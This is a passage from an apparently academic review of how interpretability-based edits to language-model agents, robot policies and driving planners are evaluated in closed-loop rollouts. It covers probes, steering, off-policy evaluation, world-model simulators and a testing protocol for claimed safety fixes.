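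Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, provide an unusually direct measurement of how an intervention spreads through a rollout. They wanted Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims (hallucinations) in long factual answers. Their system works as follows:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's activations as it writes, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
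2. If the estimate is high, the model considers the claim in a separate context and chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. The system either inserts the correction into the answer, where the model reads it as it continues, or stores it elsewhere, so that the model continues as if nothing had happened.

They also used reinforcement learning to train the model to write better corrections, which further probes scored. Compared with the original model, the number of hallucinations fell by 58% when the corrections were in the context and by 31% when they were outside it.

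| Source of the reduction | Corrections in the context | Corrections outside |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less by default | 10 points | 10 points |
| Earlier corrections improve the text that follows | 35 points | 0 |
| Corrections resolve the remaining hallucinations | 13 points | 21 points |
| Total | 58% | 31% |

Subtracting the effect of training from the 31% leaves the 21 points. The corrections seem to have worked equally well in both cases, resolving 21 of the remaining 90 points (23%) outside the context and 13 of the remaining 55 (24%) inside it. The 27-point difference in the totals therefore comes from what the model wrote after reading its corrections.

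Keeping the corrections out of the context measures the benefit of better actions in the same situations. Putting them in the context adds the effect of reaching different situations, which was helpful in this case. A test that scored corrections on fixed transcripts would have missed almost half of the benefit.

Prasad and colleagues suggest that the inserted corrections teach the model to be more cautious. The average answer did contain 7% fewer claims (59.1 instead of 63.6), but this could explain most of the effect only if the missing claims were mostly false. Inserting corrections at random places would show whether the model benefits from the specific facts or from any reminder that it makes mistakes. However, in rare cases, repeated or severe corrections made the rest of the answer degenerate.

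Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the probes' training data and also judged the final answers, so a systematic error in its judgements could inflate both totals. The intervention was text rather than an edit to the activations, but such an edit can spread in the same way because it changes the text that the model reads later.

### Probes trained on borrowed text

Labelling a model's own outputs is expensive, so researchers often train probes on text that another model wrote. This has made little difference for hallucination probes, though it seems as risky as training a driving policy only on an expert's recordings.

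In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random false item a higher score than a random true one. Training a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on text by Llama-3.1-8B instead of Mistral's own text lowered its AUC on Mistral's text by at most 0.02. Probes for five models typically lost 0.02 to 0.04 when tested on another model's text.

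*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for a probe on a separate model that reads other models' answers. Excluding one of the six answer-writing models from the training data changed the probe's AUC by only 0.003 on average.

The kind of text matters more. In the study by Obeso and colleagues, probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and training on more short examples didn't close the gap. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) also found that probes transferred poorly to new kinds of data, especially long texts. New probes trained on each kind of data still worked, so the activations contained the information, but in a form that the old probes couldn't detect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long contexts and conversations of many turns,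 which are normal for an agent.

A probe with a good AUC may also fail to produce a useful intervention. When Obeso and colleagues used their probes to stop answers that seemed to contain a hallucination, reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. In *Features as Rewards*, the probe that classified claims had an AUC of 0.94 in validation, but the system detected only 56% to 61% of hallucinations in use. The model's own text may not have made detection harder, because the two figures measure different things and, in use, the probe also depended on another probe to find the claims.

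Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that the content of a conversation can make a probe give wrong results. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true from false answers to general questions. After a conversation in which the model described spiritual energies called chakras and claimed to be a god, the probe still worked on general questions, but it scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones.

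A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect on questions about consciousness. The effect was nearly the same whether Gemma had written its side of the conversation or the researchers had replayed another model's. Science fiction stories changed the readings much less, perhaps because the model wasn't playing a role in them.

An edit can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Lampinen and colleagues found a steering direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" in an empty context. The same edit made it more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation, but still worked as intended after the consciousness conversation. They tested only a few conversations, chosen to be extreme, so the results don't show how often such reversals occur in ordinary use. But a successful test after one long conversation doesn't guarantee success after another.

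### Steering a model that uses tools

Few studies have tested steering on language models that act as agents. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, tried to stop models from calling tools unnecessarily. They told the models to begin each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Search" or "Code". GPT-4o wrote solutions to 60 problems in this format, and Chen and colleagues computed from these the average difference between a model's activations at reasoning headings and at tool headings. They then tested this direction in the model's own rollouts, adding it whenever the model was about to write a heading and letting the model continue to its final answer.

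The table shows the average number of tool calls and the accuracy, before and after steering.

| Model | Calls, maths | Accuracy, maths | Calls, recent facts | Accuracy, recent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.56 | 13.3% → 11.8% | 1.67 → 1.12 | 49% → 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0% → 48.3% | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56% → 45% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.35 → 0.52 | 46.0% → 43.5% | 1.19 → 1.20 | 59% → 47% |
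| Mistral-Small | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0% → 65.4% | 1.73 → 1.48 | 62% → 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.82 | 67.5% → 63.2% | 2.08 → 1.90 | 63% → 49% |

On maths tasks, steering removed most tool calls with a fairly small loss of accuracy, except for Mistral-Small. Chen and colleagues conclude that many of these calls were redundant, whereas questions about recent facts do require a search.

The second conclusion doesn't fit the table well. On recent facts, Mistral-Nemo searched as often as before but still lost 12 points of accuracy. Chen and colleagues also tried the opposite edit, removing the direction, which made every model search more. Accuracy on recent facts fell by 9 to 15 points, about as much as with the edit that discourages searching. Something other than missing searches must explain much of the loss. The prompt may be one cause, because the baseline used one from earlier work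 and the steered models used the new one with headings. Running the new prompt without an edit would show how much of the loss comes from steering.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) believe their *RealControlBench* is the first steering benchmark to cover both multi-turn agent tasks and safety. They used pairs of good and bad replies to single requests to compute steering directions for calling a tool, asking for missing information, or declining because no suitable tool exists. They then tested the same directions in 600 multi-turn conversations, in which a program carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results.

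With the best steering method, Qwen3-8B completed 10.5% of the conversations, compared with 8.3% without steering and 9.5% with a written instruction instead. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 7.0%, 3.0% and 4.7%, and for Gemma-2-9B they were 1.2%, 0.5% and 1.0%. Only Llama's improvement over the unsteered model is clearly too large to be chance. All three models are small and fail most of these conversations with any method, so the results may not carry over to stronger agents.

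Scores on single requests poorly predicted which method would work best over a whole conversation, as the Llama results show. A follow-up counts as correct only if the first decision was also correct.

| Method, Llama-3.1-8B | Correct first decision | Correct follow-up | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Written instruction | 41.0% | 20.8% | 4.7% |
| Direction from principal components | 29.2% | 4.0% | 5.7% |
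| Direction from a linear probe | 25.8% | 1.8% | 7.0% |

The probe direction had almost no effect on single requests but did best in full conversations. It beat the written instruction by 14 conversations out of 600, which could be chance. On Qwen, steering along a principal component gave slightly more correct first decisions than the instruction (42.0% against 40.5%), but fewer correct follow-ups (16.3% against 24.5%). Steering would have looked better in a test that stopped after the first decision.

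In the benchmark's safety test, the steered model reads a recorded agent episode and judges whether the next action is safe, rather than acting in a rollout itself. This is grade 2 evidence. The best method raised Qwen's accuracy from 37.2% to 48.3%, still below the 50% that a coin flip would average. Cai and colleagues did not test whether the steered models acted more safely.

### When the reading reaches the target but the model doesn't

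An inaccurate reading can cause more trouble when a system uses it to adjust an edit. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) divides such a system into an observer that reads a property from the activations, a controller that decides how strongly to edit, and the edit itself. CTRL-STEER, from the previous section, has the same structure.

Let z be the true value of the property, ẑ the reading, and y\* the target. The reported error is ê = y\* − ẑ and the true error is e = y\* − z. At each step, the controller adds a direction d to the activations with strength K·ê. Each unit of the edit changes the reading by g_E and the true value by g_T. The reported error is then multiplied at every step by p = 1 − K·g_E, and if both values depend linearly on the activations, the true error after T steps is

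e_T = p^T·ê_0 − m_0 − ρ(1 − p^T)·ê_0

- p^T·ê_0 is the error that the reading still shows.
- m_0 = z − ẑ is the difference between the true value and the reading at the start.
- ρ = (g_T − g_E)/g_E is how much more strongly the true value responds to the edit than the reading does. The formula multiplies it by the distance that the reading has moved.

Suppose the target is 1, the reading starts at 0 and the true value starts at −0.2, so ê_0 = 1 and m_0 = −0.2. Let K = 0.5 and g_E = 1, which gives p = 0.5, and let the true value respond only 80% as strongly as the reading, so ρ = −0.2. After ten steps the reading is 0.999, and the controller has almost stopped editing. But the true value is −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.999, or about 0.6, which is 0.4 short of the target. The formula gives the same error, 0.001 + 0.2 + 0.2 ≈ 0.4. More steps or a better choice of K would shrink only the first term, which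 is already close to zero.

Real networks aren't linear, so Erramilli tested the formula on small transformers trained to compute a known function of two yes-or-no inputs. He trained 12 networks on a function in which the inputs interact and 12 on one in which they don't. He repeatedly edited the activations after the first of two blocks, reran the rest of the network, and compared the final error with the formula's prediction.

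The predicted and actual errors correlated at 0.95, and the prediction had the right sign in 96% of conditions. After a simple recalibration on the other networks, the prediction's average error was 0.063. Predictions from the starting difference alone were off by 0.302, and predictions from the remaining reported error alone by 0.367.

The observer also had to represent interactions between the inputs. When the inputs interacted, an observer and edit direction that included their product reduced the squared error over the whole run by 29%, compared with a pair that treated the inputs separately. Including the product gave no reliable benefit when the inputs didn't interact.

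These loops repeat an edit while the network's input stays the same, so they are not rollouts in the sense used here. In an agent, the context also changes, and m_0 and ρ can change with it. The reversed edit after the chakra conversation is like a negative g_T. If the reading still responded as before, the controller would push the true value away from the target while the reported error shrank to zero. Calculating m_0 and ρ also requires knowing the true value, which researchers usually use the probe to estimate.

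### Better predictions, but not better edits

Researchers also use predictions to choose a single edit in advance. Erramilli tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Bob". Earlier work had identified 13 attention heads (components that move information between words) that influence this choice. The task was to pick a set of heads whose removal would reduce the model's preference for the right name by a chosen amount t, and apply that one edit to every test sentence.

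A predictor that allowed for interactions between groups of heads estimated the average effects of new edits better, cutting the error by 18.8% compared with one that simply added up the heads' separate effects. But the edits it chose were only 0.1% closer to the target, a difference well within chance. The reason is that an edit's average effect doesn't show how much the effect varies. If Y is the effect on one sentence and μ is the average, the loss is

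E|Y − t| = |μ − t| + J

where J is the extra loss caused by variation between sentences. If t = 1, an edit that always has an effect of 1 has no loss. An edit with an effect of 0 on half the sentences and 2 on the other half has the same average, but a loss of 1. Even someone who knew every edit's exact average would have chosen the best edit in only 3 of 30 cases.

Erramilli then trained a predictor on the same measurements to estimate the loss directly. On new sentences with t = 1, the edits it chose had a loss of 0.891, 18.5% lower than the 1.093 for edits chosen by predicted average effect. In a similar test on the larger model Qwen2.5-7B, the reduction was 8.9%. These are grade 2 results because each edit was tested on a fixed set of prompts. Variation could matter even more in an agent, where one excessive effect early on can spoil the rest of the episode.

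Even with the better predictor, the chosen edits were not always better than leaving GPT-2 unedited, which has an effect of 0 and therefore a loss of exactly t. The edits had a lower loss than this when t was 1, but a 46.2% higher loss when t was 0.5.

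## Can closed-loop results be estimated without letting the edited policy act?

Testing an edited policy on a real machine can take many hours of work, and a bad edit can break the robot or hurt someone. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of OpenVLA in which 2,500 rollouts took 100 hours of human work. Researchers can instead reuse episodes in which the original policy acted, or let the edited policy act in a simulated world.

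### Reweighting the original policy's episodes

Off-policy evaluation uses one policy's recorded episodes to estimate how well another policy would perform. The simplest version, importance sampling, gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For n recorded episodes, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives an estimate of this form:

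V̂(π′) = (1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢ Rᵢ, where Wᵢ = Πₜ π′(aₜ|sₜ) / π(aₜ|sₜ)

Rᵢ is the total reward of episode i, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. π(a|s) is the probability that the original policy takes action a in state s, and π′(a|s) is that probability for the edited policy. The world's responses also affect how likely an episode is, but they cancel out of the ratio because their effect is the same for both policies. The method therefore needs no simulator, and if its assumptions hold, the estimate is correct on average.

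An episode's weight is the product of its per-step ratios, so small differences between the two policies can compound. If the edited policy is 1.1 times as likely as the original to take the recorded action at every step, a 100-step episode gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

Suppose the original lane-keeping policy holds the wheel steady in 90% of steps and makes a small correction in the rest, and an edit raises the 90% to 99%. The edited policy then makes no corrections in 37% of its 100-step episodes, while the original does this in one episode out of 38,000. A log of 1,000 episodes from the original policy probably contains no such episode. If it does contain one, and the car stayed in its lane, that episode alone adds 13.8 to the estimated success rate, even though the true rate can't exceed 1. A typical logged episode, with ten corrections, has a weight of about 0.0000005.

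*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example where the variance grows from 2.8 at 4 steps to 5.8 billion at 64. Measuring it from 100,000 simulated episodes gave a smaller value at 64 steps than at 32, even though the true variance grows with the number of steps, because the episodes with enormous weights were too rare to appear in the sample. An estimate can therefore look stable because the log lacks the episodes that matter most.

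### Actions that the logs don't contain

Importance sampling also requires that the original policy had some chance of taking any action the edited policy takes. Many deployed policies are deterministic, so this condition often fails. If the original policy always commands 2 degrees in some situation and the edited policy commands 2.1, the ratio for the recorded action is zero. If the edit changes at least one action in every recorded episode, all the weights are zero, and the estimate is zero regardless of how well the edited policy would perform.

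Adding random variation to the original policy's actions before recording them would help, but the variation has to be large compared with the edit. If each command varies with standard deviation σ and the edit shifts every command by δ, the average squared weight after T steps is exp(Tδ²/σ²). Reweighting divides the useful number of episodes by roughly this factor. Over 100 steps, this factor is 2.7 if the shift is a tenth of σ and about 70 billion if it is half of σ.

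Language models usually sample their tokens and can output each token's probability, so the ratios are easy to compute. But an answer may contain hundreds of tokens, and an agent's task may take many thousands.

Another option is to reweight individual state-action pairs instead of whole episodes. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) defines the weight as how often the new policy would visit a state and take an action there, divided by how often that pair occurs in the data. This avoids multiplying a long chain of ratios, but it requires estimating how often the edited policy would visit each state. The data must also still cover every state and action that the edited policy would reach.

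The state must also contain everything that affects what happens next. A camera image, for example, doesn't show how heavy an object is or what another driver intends. Without complete states, the variance of general-purpose methods usually grows exponentially with the length of the task, according to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026).

Learned-value methods replace the weights with a network Q̂(s, a), trained to predict the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the edited policy. Training moves Q̂(s, a) toward the immediate reward plus Q̂ for the next state and the edited policy's action there. If the logs never contain that action, the network has to extrapolate, and the data can't correct its errors.

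Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced one for tasks with many steps. It works backwards through each recorded episode:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

V̂(sₜ) is the learned prediction for the edited policy from state sₜ, and ρₜ is the probability ratio for that step. The bracket is the difference between the recorded outcome and the prediction. When the predictions are good, this difference is small, so large weights distort the estimate less. The weighted corrections remove the error from poor predictions on average. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) describes a related method that can be accurate if either of its two components is accurate.

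An edit to a deterministic policy can make both fail at once. If it changes the first action, then ρ₁ = 0 and the formula reduces to D₁ = V̂(s₁), which is the network's estimate with no correction from the recordings.

### Estimating progress when a robot runs out of time

Recorded robot episodes have a further problem, because the only reward is often a mark for finishing the task. A robot that drops a bowl and is picking it up again when time runs out gets the same label as one that has jammed. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, address this with a value that tracks how close the task is to completion:

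V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ · min{l(s), V(s′)}

Here s′ is the next state, γ is slightly below 1, and l(s) is −1 if the task is complete and 1 otherwise. A state k steps before completion has the value 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the value is −0.81 ten steps before completion and 0.27 a hundred steps before. If an episode never completes the task, every state in it has the value 1.

A second stage replaces l(s) with the values learned from successful episodes. If a state in a timed-out episode resembles one from a success, it and the states leading up to it get a better value.

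The method was tested on a VLA moving a bowl, a diffusion policy fitting a nut onto a peg, and human demonstrations of cloth folding. It was better than every alternative at recognising when a successful episode was close to its goal. But it was consistently the worst, usually by a small margin, at recognising when a failed episode was not close to it, and missing a failure is the more dangerous error for a safety check.

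It also can't replace rollouts of the edited policy, because it learns from episodes produced by the policy under evaluation. It is "offline" only in that the calculation happens after those episodes are collected. A researcher could use it to get more information from a few rollouts of an edited policy, but training it on the original policy's rollouts would give values for the original policy.

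### Testing recovery with images made in advance

For driving, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, developed a cheaper approximation of a rollout, which NAVSIM's second version uses:

1. The planner makes a four-second plan from a real observation, and a simulator scores it with EPDMS.
2. The planner then receives synthetic images of the same scene four seconds later. The team rendered these before testing any planner, from positions around the point that the human driver had reached. The positions extend up to two metres to either side, in half-metre steps.
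3. The planner makes another four-second plan from each position, and the simulator scores these plans too.
4. The benchmark averages the second set of scores, with the most weight on positions close to where the first plan ended, and multiplies the average by the first score.

This tests recovery, so it would probably expose an edit like the earlier lane-keeping one that removed most of the steering correction.

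Across 83 planners, the method's scores correlated at 0.89 with closed-loop scores in the nuPlan simulator, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage test. Cao and colleagues chose the weighting and the rule for combining the stages partly by comparing such correlations, so tuning may explain some of this modest improvement.

The planners in that comparison received exact object positions instead of images, so the correlation is not evidence of rendering quality. In a separate check, an image-based planner scored almost the same on real images (62.3) as on rendered versions of the same views (61.0). It scored only 44.2 from the new positions, so the unfamiliar positions seem to cause most of the drop. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the scores predict performance on real roads.

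Much of the test remains non-reactive. Other vehicles follow a simple rule for responding to the car, but pedestrians repeat their recorded movements, and the planner receives no new observations during either plan. The second stage starts from a prepared position, with a motion history taken from human driving, instead of continuing the first stage. If an edit made a car slow down a little more each time it replanned, as could happen with GTRS, the second stage would interrupt the cycle. Because the weights always add up to 1, a plan that ends far from every prepared position still gets a second-stage score, based mostly on the nearest one.

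### Robot policies inside a learned simulator

A world model can generate a new image after every action, so the edited policy can produce whole rollouts without a robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared eight versions of a Google DeepMind policy in a video model and on a real two-armed robot, using more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. Its episodes lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper touched something.

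Other comparisons with real robots report good agreement. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), which used a physics simulator with realistic rendering, found correlations of at least 0.897 in its larger tests. But agreement depends heavily on the simulator's design. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), training a world model with additional state information raised its average correlation with real success rates from 0.602 to 0.885.

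*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation, 0.983 for six policies, but this result can't help with an untested edit. The paper's world model received the actions that each policy had taken in matched sessions and predicted their results. An untested edited policy has no recorded actions, so it would have to choose them from the generated images.

World models also tend to show failed attempts as successes. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed a clean lift. The paper attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed. *DreamTrue* (2026) found the same tendency after failed grasps, and additional training cut the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

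The evidence is much less encouraging for small changes in behaviour. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models against RoboTwin, a conventional robot simulator. Within each task, it correlated five policies' success rates in the world model with their success rates in RoboTwin. The best world model's correlation averaged 0.597, compared with 0.942 for a repeat of the test in RoboTwin itself. That model also poorly predicted where in a task different policies fail, with a correlation of only 0.052.

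They then looked for small scene changes that sharply altered a policy's success rate. The world models underestimated the effect in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut success from 100% to 0%. Four of the models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of just 20 points. These tests changed the scene rather than the policy, but a simulator that misses effects this large could easily miss an edit that makes a grasp slightly worse.

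### Traffic that doesn't react

In driving simulators, other drivers also have to react to what the tested car does. Learned traffic models often control every vehicle, including the tested car, during training and in competitions, so they can coordinate the vehicles to avoid each other.

*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi et al., 2025) made one car repeat its recorded path instead of letting a model control it. Realism fell noticeably in 35.6% of scenes for the model GUMP and in 16.7% for TrafficBots. In one scene, the car stopped for a yellow light and the simulated vehicle behind drove into it. A third model, SMART, was almost unaffected (0.6%).

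However, an ordinary recorded path is an easy test for simulated traffic. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) made the car turn, merge or stop differently from the recording in 2,636 scenes and counted the collisions in which another vehicle hit the car and was at fault. Replayed traffic produced 0.98 such collisions per scene and SMART 0.14, so SMART does react. But SMART's collision rate was about 11 times as high as when it controlled every vehicle. Part of that increase comes from the harder situations, which were chosen because they required a reaction. A better realism score didn't always mean better reactions.

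The choice of traffic model can greatly change how safe a planner appears. In *AutoWorld* (2026), the same rule-based planner had a collision rate of 10.5% with one traffic model and 34.5% with another. If an edit makes a car brake earlier than human drivers do, a simulator with inattentive traffic could record more rear-end collisions and make a useful fix look dangerous. If an edit makes the car cut in, traffic that always gives way would make the edit look safer than it is.

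### Why agreement may not carry over to an edited policy

These comparisons between simulation and reality used ordinary trained policies. What matters for an edit is whether the simulator makes the same error before and after it. Let b(π) be a policy's success rate in simulation minus its real success rate. Then

simulated effect of the edit = real effect + b(π′) − b(π)

If the simulator underrates both versions by ten points, the errors cancel. If the edit changes the error, they don't.

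*PrimeSim* (2026) shows how a world model can misrank policies, although it tested separate policies rather than edited versions of one, and used the LIBERO simulator in place of reality. Its own world model ranked all eight policies correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. A rival model also tracked the overall trend, but it estimated a success rate of 69.3% for a policy that achieved 82.0%, and 66.7% for one that achieved 85.0%. An improvement of 3 points therefore looked like a loss of 2.6. With 300 rollouts per policy, some of the reversal may be noise.

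An edit that changes a policy's behaviour could also change the world model's error, because it takes the policy to new situations. *Deep SPI* (2025) calls this the out-of-trajectory problem. A world model's average accuracy is known only for the data it learned from, and the model can become unreliable when a policy departs substantially from the one that produced that data. For example, if an edit makes a robot arm approach objects from an unusual angle, the training videos may contain few examples of that approach.

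Tuning an edit in a world model makes the estimated results less reliable because, as Yu and colleagues point out, optimisers tend to find the places where a model is too optimistic. A researcher who tries 50 combinations of layer and strength and keeps the highest-scoring one may be selecting the edit that benefits most from the model's errors. Comparing the world model's predictions with real-robot runs of several edited policies, including some with harmful or random edits, would show whether it predicts the effects of edits as well as it ranks ordinary policies.

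### What each substitute can justify

Rejecting a fix requires the least evidence, because a wrong rejection only loses a useful edit. If pseudo-simulation shows that an edited driving policy no longer steers back from half a metre off its path, there is little reason to test it on a road. Failures in a world model or learned traffic simulation need more checking, since the simulator may have caused them. The Veo team checked some simulated failures with real props. In one, the simulated robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block, and the real robot showed the same unsafe behaviour.

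Closed-loop simulation is the most useful substitute for ranking candidate edits, provided that the candidates' performance differs by more than the simulator's error varies from one candidate to another. Pseudo-simulation can narrow a long list of driving edits. Importance sampling can rank edits for short tasks if the original policy acted randomly enough and the importance weights stay moderate. The liveness method can help only after each candidate has produced some rollouts.

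In a few cases, it is reasonable to accept a fix based on a substitute alone. If an edit affects one randomised decision per episode and the logs include the action probabilities, importance sampling can give a trustworthy estimate, given enough episodes. A software agent can also run in an exact copy of the system it will use, so the test is a real rollout. For a car or a robot arm, the simulator's error on the edited policy remains unknown until someone runs that policy on the machine.

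## How should a fix be tested before anyone claims a safety gain?

A useless edit can look like a fix even in full rollouts. A policy that acts partly at random will sometimes succeed where it failed before, and a researcher who tries many edits will find one that looks good by luck. The protocol below guards against both problems and puts the checks that take the least work early.

1. Write down the claim: the exact edit, the operating conditions, the harm it should reduce and by how much, and the largest acceptable loss in task completion. Otherwise the team can pick whichever measure happens to improve. The definitions also have to be precise. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, describe three of the authors watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over as it put it down. Two counted a failure and one a success.
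2. Choose the edit on one set of scenarios, lock it, and test it on others. In Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, a gain of 6.9 points on development scenarios shrank to 3.9 on new ones. The new scenarios should stay unknown until the test, because repeated evaluation on a known set can encourage adaptation to it, as *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) warns.
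3. Use offline tests to reject bad edits, such as one that stops the car reacting to pedestrians. A slightly worse average error isn't enough reason to reject, since the over-correcting edit in the lane-keeping example had one and still drove better.
4. Let the edited policy act in the development scenarios, and test the interpretation again on the states it reaches. DAgger collects training data in this way, and an interpretation needs it for the same reason. If the feature now responds to something else, or changing it has a different effect, revise the edit and return to step 2.
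5. Run the edited policy and the comparison policies in full rollouts from the same new starts, with the same random seeds.
6. Repeat the test in shifted conditions, such as different lighting, object positions or traffic, because deployment will include some that the first test left out.
7. Deploy in stages, with a written rule for stopping.

A random seed can't recreate a scene for a physical robot, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend matching the starting positions with image overlays, alternating the policies within one session, and not telling the evaluator which policy is running. One of their shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts before the lab was reorganised and in 0 of 8 afterwards, from the same starting positions. If they had tested an edited policy only after the reorganisation, they would have wrongly attributed the drop to the edit.

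Every rollout should record harm, task completion, and how far the policy got through the task. Recording completion matters because a policy that never moves avoids nearly all collisions. In a pancake-flipping test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one policy had no collisions in 23 attempts but finished the task only four times. The stage records show that it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but usually failed to lift the pancake afterwards.

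### A weight edit that passed most of these steps

In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) followed much of this procedure in a robot simulator. When they told π0.5 to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", it usually dropped the cube before reaching the bowl. Moving "in the bowl" next to the cube in the instruction mostly fixed this. They concluded that the policy was attaching the destination to the wrong object.

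Their edit makes the network process the original instruction as if it had received the clearer one. For each of 17 layers, they recorded the inputs K to part of the layer under the original wording, and the difference V that the clearer wording made to the layer's contribution. They then changed the weights by

ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V

This is roughly the smallest change that turns the inputs K into the extra output V. The small number λ keeps the calculation stable.

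Offline, the edit removed all 21 recorded premature releases and left 28 correct decisions unchanged. On 32 practice starts, it raised successes from 3 to 25. Abbas and Seraj then locked the edit and tested it on 128 new starts, where successes rose from 27 to 106. The edit fixed 81 starts that had failed and broke two that had succeeded.

They also tested versions of the edit in other parts of the network. Adding a second edit in the action expert gave the closest offline match to the clearer wording, but the two edits together succeeded in 43 of 64 rollouts, compared with 55 for the first edit alone. Offline tests are therefore better for rejecting edits than for choosing the best one.

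The evidence for the improvement is stronger than the evidence for its interpretation. The same edit doubled success at picking up a pair of glasses, from 22 to 44 out of 64, although that task has no second object to confuse with the first. Abbas and Seraj suggest that the edit may strengthen a general signal to keep hold of an object, but they haven't tested this. Step 4 is meant to catch mismatches between what an edit is thought to do and what it does, because an edit that makes a robot hold on more firmly could be harmful when the robot should let go.

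The study reports no detectable harm on 13 other tasks, but each comparison used only 16 or 32 pairs of rollouts. By the study's own calculation, 32 pairs can reliably detect only changes of about 27 percentage points or more. The study also measured success rather than safety, and it included no physical robot.

### Which policies to compare

A comparison with the unedited policy alone leaves several other explanations open. Each of the following arms tests one of them.

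| Comparison arm | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Unedited policy, run twice | The policy's outcomes vary by chance |
| SAE reconstruction with no edit | Inserting the SAE caused the change |
| Random edit of equal size | Any disturbance this large would help |
| Fine-tuning or a simple rule | The same gain doesn't need interpretability |
| Weaker and stronger edits | The gain depends on one lucky setting |

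A test of a fix should include a second run of the unedited policy, which is easy to leave out. Sheng and colleagues tested a small network that took over from the original policy, π0.5, when a robot arm stalled, moved the arm for 40 steps, and then returned control. On a hammer task, 63.5% of the episodes that had failed without this correction succeeded with it. But when they reran the original policy on the same seeds, 43.2% of its failed episodes also succeeded. The true gain in overall success was 13.5 percentage points.

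A simple script that moved the arm back to an earlier position after a fixed time raised success by 15.3 points, and there was no detectable difference between the script and the trained network. On three other tasks, neither gave a detectable gain.

A random edit used as a control should match the real one as closely as possible. Abbas and Seraj kept the layers and size of their weight change but randomised its directions. The random version succeeded in 9 of 64 rollouts, compared with 13 for the unedited policy and 50 for the real edit. Giving the unedited policy a clearer instruction produced 57 successes. An edit is still useful when nobody can change the instruction, but here it didn't beat better wording.

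The reconstruction arm matters when the deployed policy will run through an SAE, because inserting an SAE can lower the score even without an edit, as it did in GTRS. Testing several strengths matters because a fixed edit can be harmless at one strength and ruin the task at another, as Babu and colleagues found. The team should choose one strength in step 2 and use the others to see whether the effect changes smoothly, because a strength picked for scoring best in the final test may have done so by luck.

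An edit of zero strength is also worth running, because it should reproduce the unedited policy. A mismatch would point to uncontrolled randomness or a fault in the test software. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), which examines how robots cope with mid-task changes, includes a similar check. For nine of ten policies, replaying episodes unchanged gave the original outcome in all 30 cases.

Sheng and colleagues give a formula that shows why good policies are hard to improve. Let b be the unedited policy's success rate, ρ the share of its failures that the change fixes, and β the share of its successes that the change breaks. Then

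change in success rate = ρ(1 − b) − βb

Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time, and an edit fixes half of its failures but breaks 6% of its successes. The success rate gains 5 percentage points and loses 5.4, so the edit makes the policy slightly worse. A demonstration that showed only the fixed failures would make the edit look like an improvement.

### How many rollouts?

For two policies with true rates p₁ and p₂, tested on separate starts, the number of rollouts needed per policy is about

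n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is calculated from the conventional 5% risk of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none and 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Aim | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall in success from 90% to 80% | 200 per policy |
| Detect a fall in success from 90% to 85% | 680 per policy |
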